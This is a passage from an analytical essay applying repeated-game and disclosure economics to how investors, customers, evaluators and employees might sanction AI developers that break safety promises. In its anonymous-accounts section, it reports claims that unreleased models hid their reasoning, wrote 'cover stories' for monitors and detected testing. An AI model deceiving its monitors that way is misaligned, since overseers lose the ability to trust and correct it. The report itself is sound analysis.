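Sanctioners can coordinate without seeing exactly the same signals. George Mailath and Stephen Morris showed in 2002 that some equilibria designed for public signals survive if the signals are private but nearly always agree. Suppose that whenever one investor sees a bad signal, the other sees one too with probability 0.95, even if it is a false alarm. An investor who sees a bad signal then expects the other to refuse to invest, even if she is sure that the developer complied, so the threat to refuse remains credible.

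Agreement between signals can matter more for coordination than their accuracy. Two investors who receive the same flawed briefing may coordinate better than two who have excellent but separate sources. AI oversight benefits from several independent checks because they are unlikely to make the same mistake, but that independence can also make coordination harder.

Hörner and Olszewski (2006), in *How Robust is the Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Monitoring?*, explain that Mailath and Morris's result requires each player to clearly prefer following its strategy, and each strategy to depend only on a fixed number of recent observations. Punishing forever after one bad signal violates the second condition. If one player saw the signal and another missed it, they may disagree permanently about whether the punishment has begun. With limited memory, the disputed signal eventually becomes too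 old to affect what either player does. Sanctioners who judge a developer by its conduct over the past year may therefore coordinate better than those who vow never to deal with it again.

Hörner and Olszewski also report that Mailath and Morris wrongly believed one of their constructions had a limited memory. Hörner and Olszewski prove a folk theorem for almost-public signals in another way. Their players alternate between normal play and periods in which they use their actions to tell each other what should happen next. The proof requires at least as many signals as combinations of actions, plus a random event that everyone can see, such as a lottery draw. The strategies also use a longer memory as players become more patient.

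Some signals about AI developers may be almost public within a small group. The American and British institutes have tested models jointly, so each has a good idea of what the other saw. A leak that circulates among a few large investors might do the same for them. METR's private reports to the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report had no such effect, because each company received only its own report. Most customers receive no private signal, so they have none that could match anyone else's.

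### Sanctioners who do not mind either way

In a second solution, players don't need to guess what others have seen. In 2002 Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, constructed what economists call belief-free equilibria. Each player expects the same payoff from cooperating as from defecting, whatever the other has observed, so it is willing to follow a rule such as cooperating more often after a good signal than after a bad one.

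Aoyagi and colleagues work out the rule for a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's payoff is 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by *g* and lowers the other's by 1 + *g*. Signals are wrong with probability *e*. A player cooperates with probability *x* after a good signal and *y* after a bad one.

If you defect, you gain *g* now. You also raise the chance that your partner sees a bad signal by 1 − 2*e*, which makes them less likely to cooperate in the next round. Each bad signal lowers that chance by *x* − *y*, and their cooperation is worth 1 + *g* to you. With discount factor *d*, you are indifferent if

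*g* = *d* · (1 − 2*e*) · (*x* − *y*) · (1 + *g*),

so the strength of retaliation has to be

*x* − *y* = *g* / (*d* · (1 − 2*e*) · (1 + *g*)).

In the experiment, *g* was about 0.36, *d* was 0.9 and *e* was 0.1, so *x* − *y* had to be about 0.37. A player who always cooperated after a good signal would still cooperate about 63% of the time after a bad one.

Less reliable signals require stronger retaliation, but *x* − *y* cannot exceed 1. With these values of *g* and *d*, *x* − *y* reaches 1 when about 35% of signals are wrong. Anyone with less accurate information cannot deter defection with this rule. This includes customers who know nothing about a developer's internal conduct, because their guesses would be wrong half the time.

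The indifference is also fragile. *(Ab)using Indifference* (Barton, 2026) proves that belief-free equilibria with any real cooperation disappear if players' preferences are even slightly private. Suppose one customer likes a developer's model a little more than anyone realises. That customer stays whether the signal is good or bad, and the others cannot restore its indifference by adjusting their behaviour because they do not know its exact preferences. The paper is not about AI, but customers do differ in how much they like a model and how hard they would find it to switch.

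Barton identifies two ways to avoid this result. Players have a reason to use their signals if the signals are slightly correlated, because each player's signal then helps predict what others will do. They also have a reason if the information affects what they want. For example, a hospital that learns of a weak safeguard may leave because it worries about its patients' data, whatever others do.

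### More accurate signals and longer records

Hörner and Olszewski proved in a separate paper that cooperation is possible in very general games if monitoring is almost perfect, meaning that each player almost always sees what the others did. The investor example shows one reason accuracy helps when breaches are rare but not impossible. If each signal detected a breach with probability 0.999 and gave a false alarm with probability 0.001, the investors would act as long as they expected breaches in at least 0.1% of periods, rather than at least 2.6%. Few signals about AI developers are that accurate, because even insiders can misread what they see.

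Players with poor signals can collect more of them. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma that holds for signals of any accuracy, provided they are independent. In the strategies behind this result, players behave the same way throughout a long review phase, then judge each other on the whole record.

*The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) illustrates the idea with a daily signal that is good 60% of the time if a player cooperates and 30% of the time if it defects. One day's signal is weak evidence, but over a year a cooperator produces about 219 good signals and a defector about 110. A player who inferred cooperation from 165 or more good signals, and defection from fewer, would almost never be wrong.

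Outsiders see an AI developer's internal conduct far less often. METR published only three evaluations of OpenAI's models between August 2025 and June 2026, so at that rate it would need about two years to produce six. With six signals as weak as Sugaya's, the best simple rule is to accuse a developer that gets fewer than three good ones. This rule would wrongly accuse an honest developer 18% of the time and clear a dishonest one 26% of the time. A single METR evaluation is probably much more informative than one of these signals, but it covers only part of what the company promised.

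A player under review must also not know how the review is going. If it learns halfway through that its record is excellent, it can safely defect for the rest of the phase. AI developers often know, because evaluators send them interim findings so that they can fix problems. This helps safety, but it also lets a dishonest developer see which lapses the evaluator has missed.

### Actions that carry messages

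When several players have to punish together, they may review the record and reach different conclusions. Yamamoto solves this by using some review phases for communication, in which players choose actions to show the others what they concluded. The others see these actions only through noisy signals, so the players use further phases to check that they understood the messages in the same way.

Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, used all of these ideas to prove a folk theorem for nearly all games with private monitoring. He divides the game into long phases and arranges the players in a ring, so that each controls the payoff of the next. A phase works as follows:

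1. Each player chooses a generous or a harsh strategy towards the next player. Both choices are optimal whatever the others have seen, so nobody has to guess at this point.
2. The players reveal their choices to each other through their actions.
3. They play many rounds and keep a record of their signals.
4. They use their actions again to report what they saw, and each player's record helps decide whether it will be generous or harsh in the next phase.

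The theorem has three main assumptions. Players must be patient enough, although the theorem does not give one level of patience that suffices for every game. Each player's payoff must be able to vary separately, so that the others can punish one player without always punishing someone else too. Finally, each player must have many possible signals. Sugaya's simple sufficient condition is that each has at least twice as many signals as there are actions across all players, or 12 signals each for three players with two actions apiece, though he notes that fewer would do.

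The theorem is hard to apply to AI partly because evaluators and employees, who have the signals, can often impose only small sanctions themselves, while customers, who could take away much of a developer's revenue, have few signals. Evaluators and employees could still communicate through their actions, and a resignation may be the clearest example.

Such messages work only if people know how to read them. Anthropic's customers, for example, could not tell what the American government's restrictions of June 2026 meant. The players in Sugaya's theorem know each other's strategies in advance and can repeat a message until it gets through. Real sanctioners have not agreed on what their actions mean, and an investor who has already sold all its shares cannot repeat the message by selling them again.

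Players who cannot send messages might pay for better information instead. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games with Observation Costs*, let each player buy an accurate view of what the others have just done. Sufficiently patient players can then cooperate however much this costs, because they need to look only occasionally. Ordinary customers cannot buy a view of a developer's training runs. A government buyer or very large investor might be able to demand one as a condition of purchase or investment, but would have to negotiate that with the developer, whereas Miyagawa and colleagues assume that players can look without anyone noticing.

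### Limited patience and rare signals

The folk theorems show what happens as players become extremely patient, but say little about a developer that expects the AI race to be over in a few years. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, are more useful here. They prove the limit on deterrence behind Wolitzky's square-root rule:

gain from a deviation ≤ √( *d*/(1−*d*) × detectability × variance of payoffs ).

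Detectability is how much a deviation changes the signals. The limit applies to private as well as public signals. It would hold even if a neutral mediator collected everyone's signals and privately advised each player what to do.

Suppose informative signals about a developer arrive in only one period out of twenty, instead of every period. Detectability falls to a twentieth, so the largest gain that players can deter falls by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Impatience also lowers this limit. If *d* drops from 0.9 to 0.8, *d*/(1−*d*) drops from 9 to 4, and the limit falls by a third.

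Even the mediator cannot beat this limit, so freer speech cannot make up for too little evidence. Protecting evaluators and employees who want to speak will not deter a kind of breach that nobody outside a company's leadership can detect. But letting people speak could help a great deal when good evidence is scattered among people who are not allowed to share it, as with many of the breaches that employees can see.

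### How people behave in laboratories and cartels

The experiment by Aoyagi and colleagues, in which cooperation held up under private monitoring, had 206 subjects at New York University. These are the results for the last four games, after the subjects had gained experience, from the 2015 version of the study:

| | Perfect monitoring | Public monitoring | Private monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
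| Cooperated over all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |

Overall cooperation did not differ by a statistically significant amount between public and private monitoring. Pairs also matched each other's choices fairly well after the first round. Both players cooperated or both defected 66% of the time under private monitoring and 71% under public monitoring.

The researchers estimated which strategies best explained the subjects' choices. Under private monitoring, about 27% always defected. Another 20% kept a running count, adding a point for a good signal and subtracting one for a bad signal, and cooperated as long as the count was not negative. This is a crude form of review strategy, and players can use it without elaborate guesses about what the other player has seen. Aoyagi and colleagues conclude in the published 2019 version that such changes in strategy reduce the harm done by noisy signals.

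In *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019) gave half of 224 students in Tokyo signals that were right 90% of the time, and the other half signals that were right 70% of the time. Each pair had a 29 in 30 chance of playing another round, so future payoffs mattered a great deal, and defecting gained a player relatively little (*g* was 2/9).

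| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Retaliation (difference between the two rows above) | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Retaliation that makes the other player indifferent | 0.24 | 0.47 |

Subjects with poor signals needed to retaliate more strongly but retaliated slightly less. According to the indifference formula, when signals were 70% accurate, the other player gained 0.22 by defecting and lost about 0.14 through reduced cooperation in the next round, a net gain. With 90% accuracy, the loss was about 0.35, which outweighed the gain. Many subjects with poor signals cooperated anyway, which is encouraging, but a developer with a team of lawyers and accountants may be quicker to notice when a breach is profitable.

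The two studies disagree about why people often let a bad signal pass. Aoyagi and colleagues think many wait for further bad signals. Kayaba and colleagues estimate that more than half of their subjects reacted only to the latest signal, but partly at random. The difference matters to a developer because its first breach is fairly safe if sanctioners wait for a second bad signal, while any breach might be sanctioned if they react partly at random.

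Public signals may matter most when cooperation is costly compared with its benefits. In another experiment, reported in *Private Monitoring Revisited*, subjects cooperated more with public than with private signals only under that condition. Some safety promises are costly in this way, such as a promise to monitor models closely during training.

These were all two-person games in which a player could punish the other without help, so they did not test whether several punishers can coordinate. The subjects also kept the same partner throughout each game. Aoyagi and colleagues describe an experiment by Duffy and Ochs (2009) in which people met a different member of their group each round and did not know what happened in other pairs. Cooperation broke down even in groups small enough that theory allows it, and later studies found cooperation only in very small groups.

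The people who might sanction AI developers also change. Customers come and go, investors sell their shares, and officials leave after elections. A new official may not know what a predecessor learned privately or how that predecessor planned to respond.

Businesses in real cartels seem to avoid relying on private signals when they can. According to research that Aoyagi and colleagues review, members of cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to share their sales figures with each other. They also sold products to each other to transfer profits. Other cartels used industry associations to collect and spread information. These businesses had a lot of money at stake, and they created a shared record despite having strong reasons to keep their dealings secret.

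### Sanctions that one party can impose alone

Many sanctions need no coordination. California's Attorney General can sue a developer over its published framework without waiting for any investor, and a national government can cancel a contract or restrict exports. Anyone acting alone must still decide whether a bad signal is a false alarm, but need not guess what others have seen. A regulator may also have the legal power to demand documents and check the signal.

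Requiring several parties to agree has one real advantage, which is that it protects honest developers. With the signals from the investor example, the chances of a sanction in each period are:

| Who has to act | Chance of sanctioning a breach | Chance of sanctioning an honest developer |
|---|---|---|
| One particular investor | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Either of two investors | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Both investors | 0.81 | 0.0004 |

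If both investors have to act for a sanction to take effect, an honest developer is sanctioned about once in 2,500 periods, instead of once in 50 with a single investor. This assumes that they always act on a bad signal, which they will do only if each expects the other to.

Some sanctions fall between these cases because their effects add up. A recruit who turns down a job does a little damage whatever others do, and so does a customer that leaves because it is worried about its own data. A boycott meant to change the developer's policy is different, because a customer that cares only about the policy has little reason to leave unless enough others will too.

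Sanctions that add up could deter a breach without coordination if enough people had good signals. In the basic example, a breach gained the developer 20 and future trust was worth 90. Suppose this trust comes equally from many customers, and a share *s* of them have private signals that each detect a breach with probability 0.9. If customers who see a bad signal leave for good, the expected loss from a breach is 0.9 × *s* × 90, ignoring false alarms. This exceeds 20 once *s* is above about a quarter. Hardly any customers have such a signal today, and the people who could give them one are mostly testers, evaluators and employees whom contracts and secrecy rules prevent from speaking.

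## What outsiders can infer from silence, redactions and resignations

A contract can stop an evaluator from describing what it found, but outsiders may still notice that no report appeared, that a company blacked out a paragraph, or that a researcher quit two months before a payout. Economists have studied when such omissions and actions count as evidence, mostly by asking why sellers reveal or hide the quality of their goods.

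### When hiding a result looks like an admission

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their product may do so even if nobody requires it. Suppose everyone knows that each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, which it can publish or hide but not fake. If customers assume that a hidden score is about average, a developer with a 90 will publish to avoid looking mediocre, and so will every other developer above 50. The scores still hidden now average about 25, so everyone above 25 publishes too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a developer with the lowest possible score has nothing to gain by publishing.

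It works only if customers know that the score exists and are suspicious when they don't see it. People are often not suspicious enough. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) that laboratory subjects who could reveal or hide a number often hid low ones, and that the people guessing the hidden numbers guessed too high.

Anthropic announced that the UK AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the institute did not publish its results. AI customers do not seem to have treated this silence as an admission of poor results. They may have been right, since a government institute can have security reasons for keeping results private.

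OpenAI's more recent silence about whether the Hugging Face attack crossed a safety threshold is harder to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that several outside experts thought the attack might have crossed the "critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at that level until it has better controls. By 29 July it had not confirmed whether the attack met the threshold. OpenAI had more evidence than anyone else, so its silence looked bad, but it had disclosed the attack only eight days earlier and may not have reached a conclusion.

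### When silence gives cover

If outsiders are unsure whether a company has any information, a company with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with nothing to report. Ronald Dye analysed this in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985).

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 20 are unsafe. Evaluators test 70 of the 100, chosen without regard to safety, so 14 of those tested are unsafe and 56 are safe. The tests are always right. The 56 safe developers publish their results and the 14 unsafe ones say nothing. The 30 untested developers, 6 of them unsafe, have nothing to publish. The chance that a silent developer is unsafe is therefore 20/44, or about 0.45. If outsiders knew that a particular silent developer had taken the test, the chance would be 1.

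The cover is better when tests are rare:

| Share of developers tested | Chance that a silent developer is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 30% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 |

Real tests also make mistakes. If a test catches 90% of unsafe developers and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, a developer known to have hidden its result is unsafe with probability 0.69 rather than 1.

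METR's staff deliberately keep outsiders in doubt by refusing to say whether they have access to a model. This protects a developer's launch plans, but also a developer with a bad result.

### Silent exits and what announcements would change

METR's Frontier Risk Report let developers leave without being named, which can hide bad findings in the same way. A developer that the report does not name may have received no invitation, turned one down, or joined and then left after reading its private report. If outsiders put the chance that it joined at 10%, and assume that any company with bad findings would leave, its absence raises their estimate of the probability that it is unsafe only from 0.20 to 0.22, which is too small a change to justify punishing the company.

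The four companies that stayed will find it harder to explain an absence next time. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. If one of the four is missing from the second report, outsiders will know that it worked with METR before and that METR probably asked it again. The company could still say it was too busy.

If evaluators announced every evaluation when it began, without disclosing the results, outsiders could more easily tell which silent developers had hidden a result and which had never taken a test. In the example with 100 developers, 44 are silent. The 14 that hid a result are all unsafe, while 6 of the 30 that never took a test are unsafe, which matches the original rate of 0.20.

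Suppose a large customer drops a developer only if it is more likely than not to be unsafe. Without announcements, the customer drops nobody, because a silent developer's chance of being unsafe is only 0.45. With announcements, it drops the 14, so the chance that an unsafe developer loses the customer rises from zero to 0.7, even though nobody has published a bad result. A more cautious customer, who leaves at 0.4, would drop all 44 silent developers without announcements, including 24 safe ones, but only the 14 with announcements. Safe developers that nobody has tested therefore have a selfish reason to support announcements.

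However, access is voluntary, and developers usually run their own tests before giving outsiders access. Suppose the 20 unsafe developers know what an evaluator would find and refuse to take part, while 56 of the safe ones pass and publish as before. That leaves 44 untested developers, of which 20 are unsafe, and the chance is back at 0.45. To prevent this, evaluators would also have to announce which developers had turned them down. They would have to do so at the start, because a company that can leave before anyone hears of the evaluation looks the same to outsiders as one that never joined.

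An evaluator that has promised not to name companies could publish a regular statement that no company had left an assessment early, and drop the statement if one did. Some internet companies have used similar statements, known as warrant canaries, to hint at secret government orders. A developer's lawyers might argue that dropping the statement breached the contract. If several companies were under assessment, outsiders would learn that at least one had left, but not which.

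### What a redaction gives away

Readers can see a marked redaction but not the reason for it. Suppose that out of 1,000 reports, 100 contain a redaction that hides something damaging, and another 540 contain only redactions that protect trade secrets. The probability that a redacted report hides something damaging is then 100/640, or about 16%.

An evaluator who has read the full text can tell readers a lot about the redactions without revealing any of the redacted text. Suppose it adds a redaction summary statement, in which it warns readers whenever the missing material matters to its conclusions. This is true of 80 of the damaging redactions and 54 of the harmless ones, so if there is a warning, the chance of something damaging is 80/134, or about 60%. If the evaluator reports that nothing important is missing, the chance falls to 20/506, or about 4%.

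The reassurance depends on how strict the evaluator is. If it warned about only 40 of the 100 damaging redactions, a clean statement would lower the chance only from 16% to 11%. METR objected to relatively few redactions in the Frontier Risk Report, so its clean statement is less reassuring than one from a stricter evaluator. Readers can also learn from a missing statement only if they expected one. METR included one in both the Frontier Risk Report and its report on the Hugging Face attack, so a similar report without one would now raise questions.

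### Certifiers who choose what to reveal

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) explains why a certifier might prefer to reveal very little. Suppose a product is worth anything from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and only the seller knows the actual value. A single certifier can discover it. The certifier announces a fee and what it will disclose, and the seller then decides whether to pay.

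If the certifier publishes exact values, a seller pays only if its product is worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee is $50. Half of the sellers pay it, so the certifier earns $25 per seller on average. If the certifier instead gives the same certificate to everyone who pays, buyers learn nothing about individual products. But if they assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, every seller needs one. Certified products are then worth $50 on average and sell for that, so the certifier can charge each seller almost $50 and nearly double its income.

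In Lizzeri's more general version, the certifier reveals at most whether the product is worth trading. He also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

The White House accord could produce certificates of this sort. A company without an auditor would look bad, so every company would hire one. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and if the public learns only that an audit took place, it cannot tell a good company from a bad one. Competition between auditors may not help if companies can pick the auditor that reveals the least. METR fits the model less well because it takes no fees from developers.

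### An open letter that employers endorsed

Employees can also send messages without disclosing anything confidential. Outsiders have more reason to believe such a message if the sender loses something by sending it, particularly if the loss would deter someone with no real concern. By this standard, the open letter of July 2026 was weak evidence about any one company.

Employees of several frontier developers published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reprints the full text. The signatories warn of a real risk that AI's abilities will quickly outgrow people's ability to understand or control them. They ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but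 they do not call for a slowdown now. A 28 July copy of the signatory list in akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day, the list had 1,224 entries.

An outsider could learn from the letter that this worry was common among people who work with the most advanced models, even at companies that compete fiercely. The letter also made the worry common knowledge among employees, who could now see how many colleagues shared it.

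The letter contained no accusations against any company and revealed almost nothing about whether any developer had kept its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees could therefore sign without much fear of displeasing their employer. The quarter who signed anonymously may have been less confident of this, or may just have wanted to avoid public attention.

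Comparing companies by their number of signatories would be a mistake, because an investor who treated signatures as complaints would punish the company whose employees could speak most easily. thezvi quotes a calculation, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The more likely explanation for the difference is that Anthropic attracts people who worry about AI and that they felt free to sign, though its staff could also have seen more alarming things.

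The letter's wording was vague on purpose. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could make readers think of models that hack other companies, while many signatories had human extinction in mind. thezvi agreed that the letter was as ambiguous as possible but defended the ambiguity because it let people with different views sign. A more specific letter would have told outsiders more about what each signatory believed, but fewer people would have signed it. No sanctions followed, and the letter had not asked for any.

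### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon's name is on the July list. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were racing towards AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives." *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

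This message cost Coxon more than a signature would have. He told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. Someone who wanted attention but did not believe the warning would probably have waited two more months for the shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, which might have given him a reason to criticise Anthropic, but he criticised OpenAI too.

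Outsiders had good reason to think that Coxon was sincere. He also gave them useful information about safety tests when he said that models now routinely detect when they are being tested. But when Axios asked about Anthropic's conduct, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He feared that it would do so later, under competitive pressure. His resignation is therefore evidence of danger, but his interview is, if anything, slight evidence that Anthropic had kept its promises, at least in the parts of the company he saw.

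The responses to Coxon's warning were as broad as the warning itself. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that argues the two had never disagreed about the facts. Amodei also called for slower development of the most advanced models and said Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators, according to a Bloomberg extract posted in *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (LampLighter, 2026). It is unclear how much of this was due to Coxon, because Anthropic had been calling for a way to coordinate a pause since June.

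David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left the company less than a month later and explained why in The Atlantic. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, adds that he led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework* and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. These roles put him in an unusually good position to compare OpenAI's promises with its practice.

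Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and was not taking enough care as it rushed from one launch to the next. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wanted AI companies to adopt the layers of backup and slow planning used in nuclear power plants. His main example was OpenAI's failure to stop its models from going rogue during testing, which the public already knew about. Outsiders learned that a main author of the framework did not think the company was being careful enough. Published accounts of his essay do not mention any clause of the framework that OpenAI had broken.

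Robinson's reputation made some people take the resignation more seriously. J. Nathan Matias, a researcher who knows him, called him one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew and said on social media that his leaving should prompt action (Matias, 2026). Others were more suspicious, and 凤凰网 quotes readers who wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. The request is reasonable because leaving is a much smaller sacrifice for someone who is already rich. Disclosure would also help people like Coxon, who could show what they had given up.

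OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. These improvements are relevant, but Robinson's criticism was too general for anyone to check whether they addressed it.

### Anonymous accounts

In *Scoop*, an Axios article published on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The models had become difficult or perhaps impossible to control in internal tests. Some hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

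Much of this concerned models that outsiders could not examine, so it was more informative than another general warning about AI. But the Axios article did not link most of its claims to a particular company or model, and readers could not tell how many sources had seen the tests themselves. Accounts from two dozen people are strong evidence if each of them watched a model deceive its monitors, but little better than one account if they all heard about it from the same colleague. Readers have to trust that Axios checked this, much as they trust METR's judgment of redactions.

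Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In the replies Axios reported, neither company addressed the claim about cover stories.

### Other reasons to resign

Counting resignations can mislead outsiders about whether an AI company is keeping its safety promises, because people leave for many reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" but did not say why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned the same week over the company's plans for advertising in ChatGPT. According to Gizmodo's *There Was Just an Unusually Unsettling Pentagon-Related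 Resignation at OpenAI*, Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI over its deal with the Pentagon and wrote that she had deep respect for Altman and the team.

Large companies will also have some alarming resignations even if they behave well. Suppose that each year one employee in 5,000 at a developer that keeps its promises quits with a public warning. The LinkedIn figures put Anthropic's staff at 5,567, so a company of that size would have a 67% chance of at least one such resignation in a year. If the rate is four times as high at a developer that breaks its promises, at least one such resignation there is almost certain. An outsider who had put the chance of a breach at 20%, and learned only that there had been at least one such resignation in a year, should raise it to just 27%. Learning that there had been exactly four would raise it from 20% to about 69%. These rates are invented. Real resignations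 can also encourage others, so four in one month may be weaker evidence than four spread over a year.

### Those who stay

Employees who stay may know more than those who leave. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there and has a much broader view of the company's safety work, stayed, but he said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

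Hubinger's example shows that an employee who stays is not necessarily satisfied. Some stay because they think a worried researcher can do more good inside the company, and others because they want their shares to vest. The silence of other employees is even harder to interpret. They may have seen nothing wrong, or they may have seen a breach and kept quiet because of an NDA. In Dye's terms, employees with nothing to report make it harder for outsiders to identify those who are withholding something.

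Resigning also ends an employee's access to new information. Robinson can write more essays, but he no longer sees OpenAI's internal safety work, and what he knows will soon be out of date.

### Alarms that name no promise

The biggest weakness of these messages is that none identified a broken promise, which limits who can respond. A recruit can turn down a job because of a general feeling that a company is careless, but California's Attorney General cannot sue on that basis. The company also cannot clear its name, because it does not know what it would have to disprove.

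General warnings may not deter breaches either. By his own account, Coxon would have resigned even if Anthropic had cut no corners. If investors sold a developer's shares after every such warning, they would punish honest and dishonest developers alike, which weakens deterrence just as arbitrary government sanctions do. The warnings may still be good reasons for new laws, and Sanders used Coxon's to argue for them.

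Specific claims have worked better than vague ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's account of the unapproved GPT-4 test in India named a company, a model and a rule, so journalists could put it to Microsoft and get it confirmed. But specific claims are the most likely to breach an NDA. An employee who has seen a rule broken may publish only a vague warning because the NDA allows nothing more, so outsiders can't infer from vagueness that there was nothing specific to report.

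Outsiders could learn more by asking every departing employee whether they know of any breach of the company's published safety framework. Coxon has already answered a similar question. An employee who has seen no breach can usually say so without upsetting anyone, so if most leavers gave that answer, a refusal to comment would start to suggest that the employee knew of a breach. Companies could prevent this inference by telling staff never to answer, as METR does with questions about its access to models, but that would also stop former employees from clearing the company.

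## How to get truthful reports from those who know

People who are free to speak may still have reasons not to tell the truth. An employee who owns shares in a developer loses money if a bad report lowers the share price, an evaluator may want the developer to invite it back, and a competitor may be too ready to believe an accusation. Economists have worked out when people will honestly report something that only they saw, often by studying how cartel members could trust each other's sales figures.

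### From private suspicion to public announcement

Two papers in the May 1998 issue of *Econometrica* let players in a repeated game with private monitoring send each other public messages. Matsushima and Kandori (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, start with firms that, like the cement suppliers described earlier, can judge only from their own sales whether a rival is secretly cutting prices. If every firm announces what it saw, they can all base the punishment on the same announcements alone. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, reached a similar result, and both papers prove folk theorems for players who can communicate this way.

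Announcements would help the two investors in the earlier example, who could force a developer to change course only if both refused it money. Suppose they agree to refuse whenever both have announced a bad signal. Once both have announced one, each knows the other will refuse, even if they privately think it was a false alarm.

Public messages solve the coordination problem only if people have a reason to send honest ones. An investor who sees a bad signal but is sure that the developer complied does not want to lose a good investment over a false alarm, so it says that it saw nothing. Compte notes that players do not want to trigger a sanction that would also hurt them.

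### Reporters with nothing to gain or lose

*Collusion through Mediated Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Aoyagi, 2005) gives a condition for honest reporting. A player's future payoff must either not depend on its own report or also depend on other players' reports. Otherwise, the player will always make the report that gives it the highest payoff, regardless of what it saw.

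A group of three or more players can keep a reporter's payoff from depending on its report. Obara's *Folk Theorem with Communication* (2005) explains that some punishments in the 1998 papers transfer future profits from one player to another based on what the remaining players report. Suppose firm C reports that firm A gave secret discounts. A then gives up some business to firm B, and C neither gains nor loses. Because B gains what A loses, the group as a whole loses little or nothing from a false alarm.

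With two firms, only the accuser could receive the business, so it would profit from a false accusation. Three firms are not always enough either, because C's signals must also show whether A or B cheated. Otherwise the group will not know whom to punish.

An outside evaluator that takes no fees from developers and owns no shares in them comes close to meeting the condition financially, but it doesn't meet the condition if the developer can end its access after a critical report. The evaluator would come closer if a contract guaranteed it access for several years regardless of what it published, or if someone other than the developer chose it.

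Employees are less neutral. An employee who owns $2 million in shares and expects a report to lower the price by 5% stands to lose $100,000, even if nobody retaliates. Employees who have sold all their shares don't have this reason to stay silent. An investor who has bet on the price falling has a reason to exaggerate.

A perfectly neutral reporter also has no reason to speak. If telling the truth means an unpleasant meeting with lawyers, such an employee will keep quiet. Whistleblower rewards can outweigh such deterrents, but a large enough reward might attract false reports unless someone checks them.

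### Checking reports against each other

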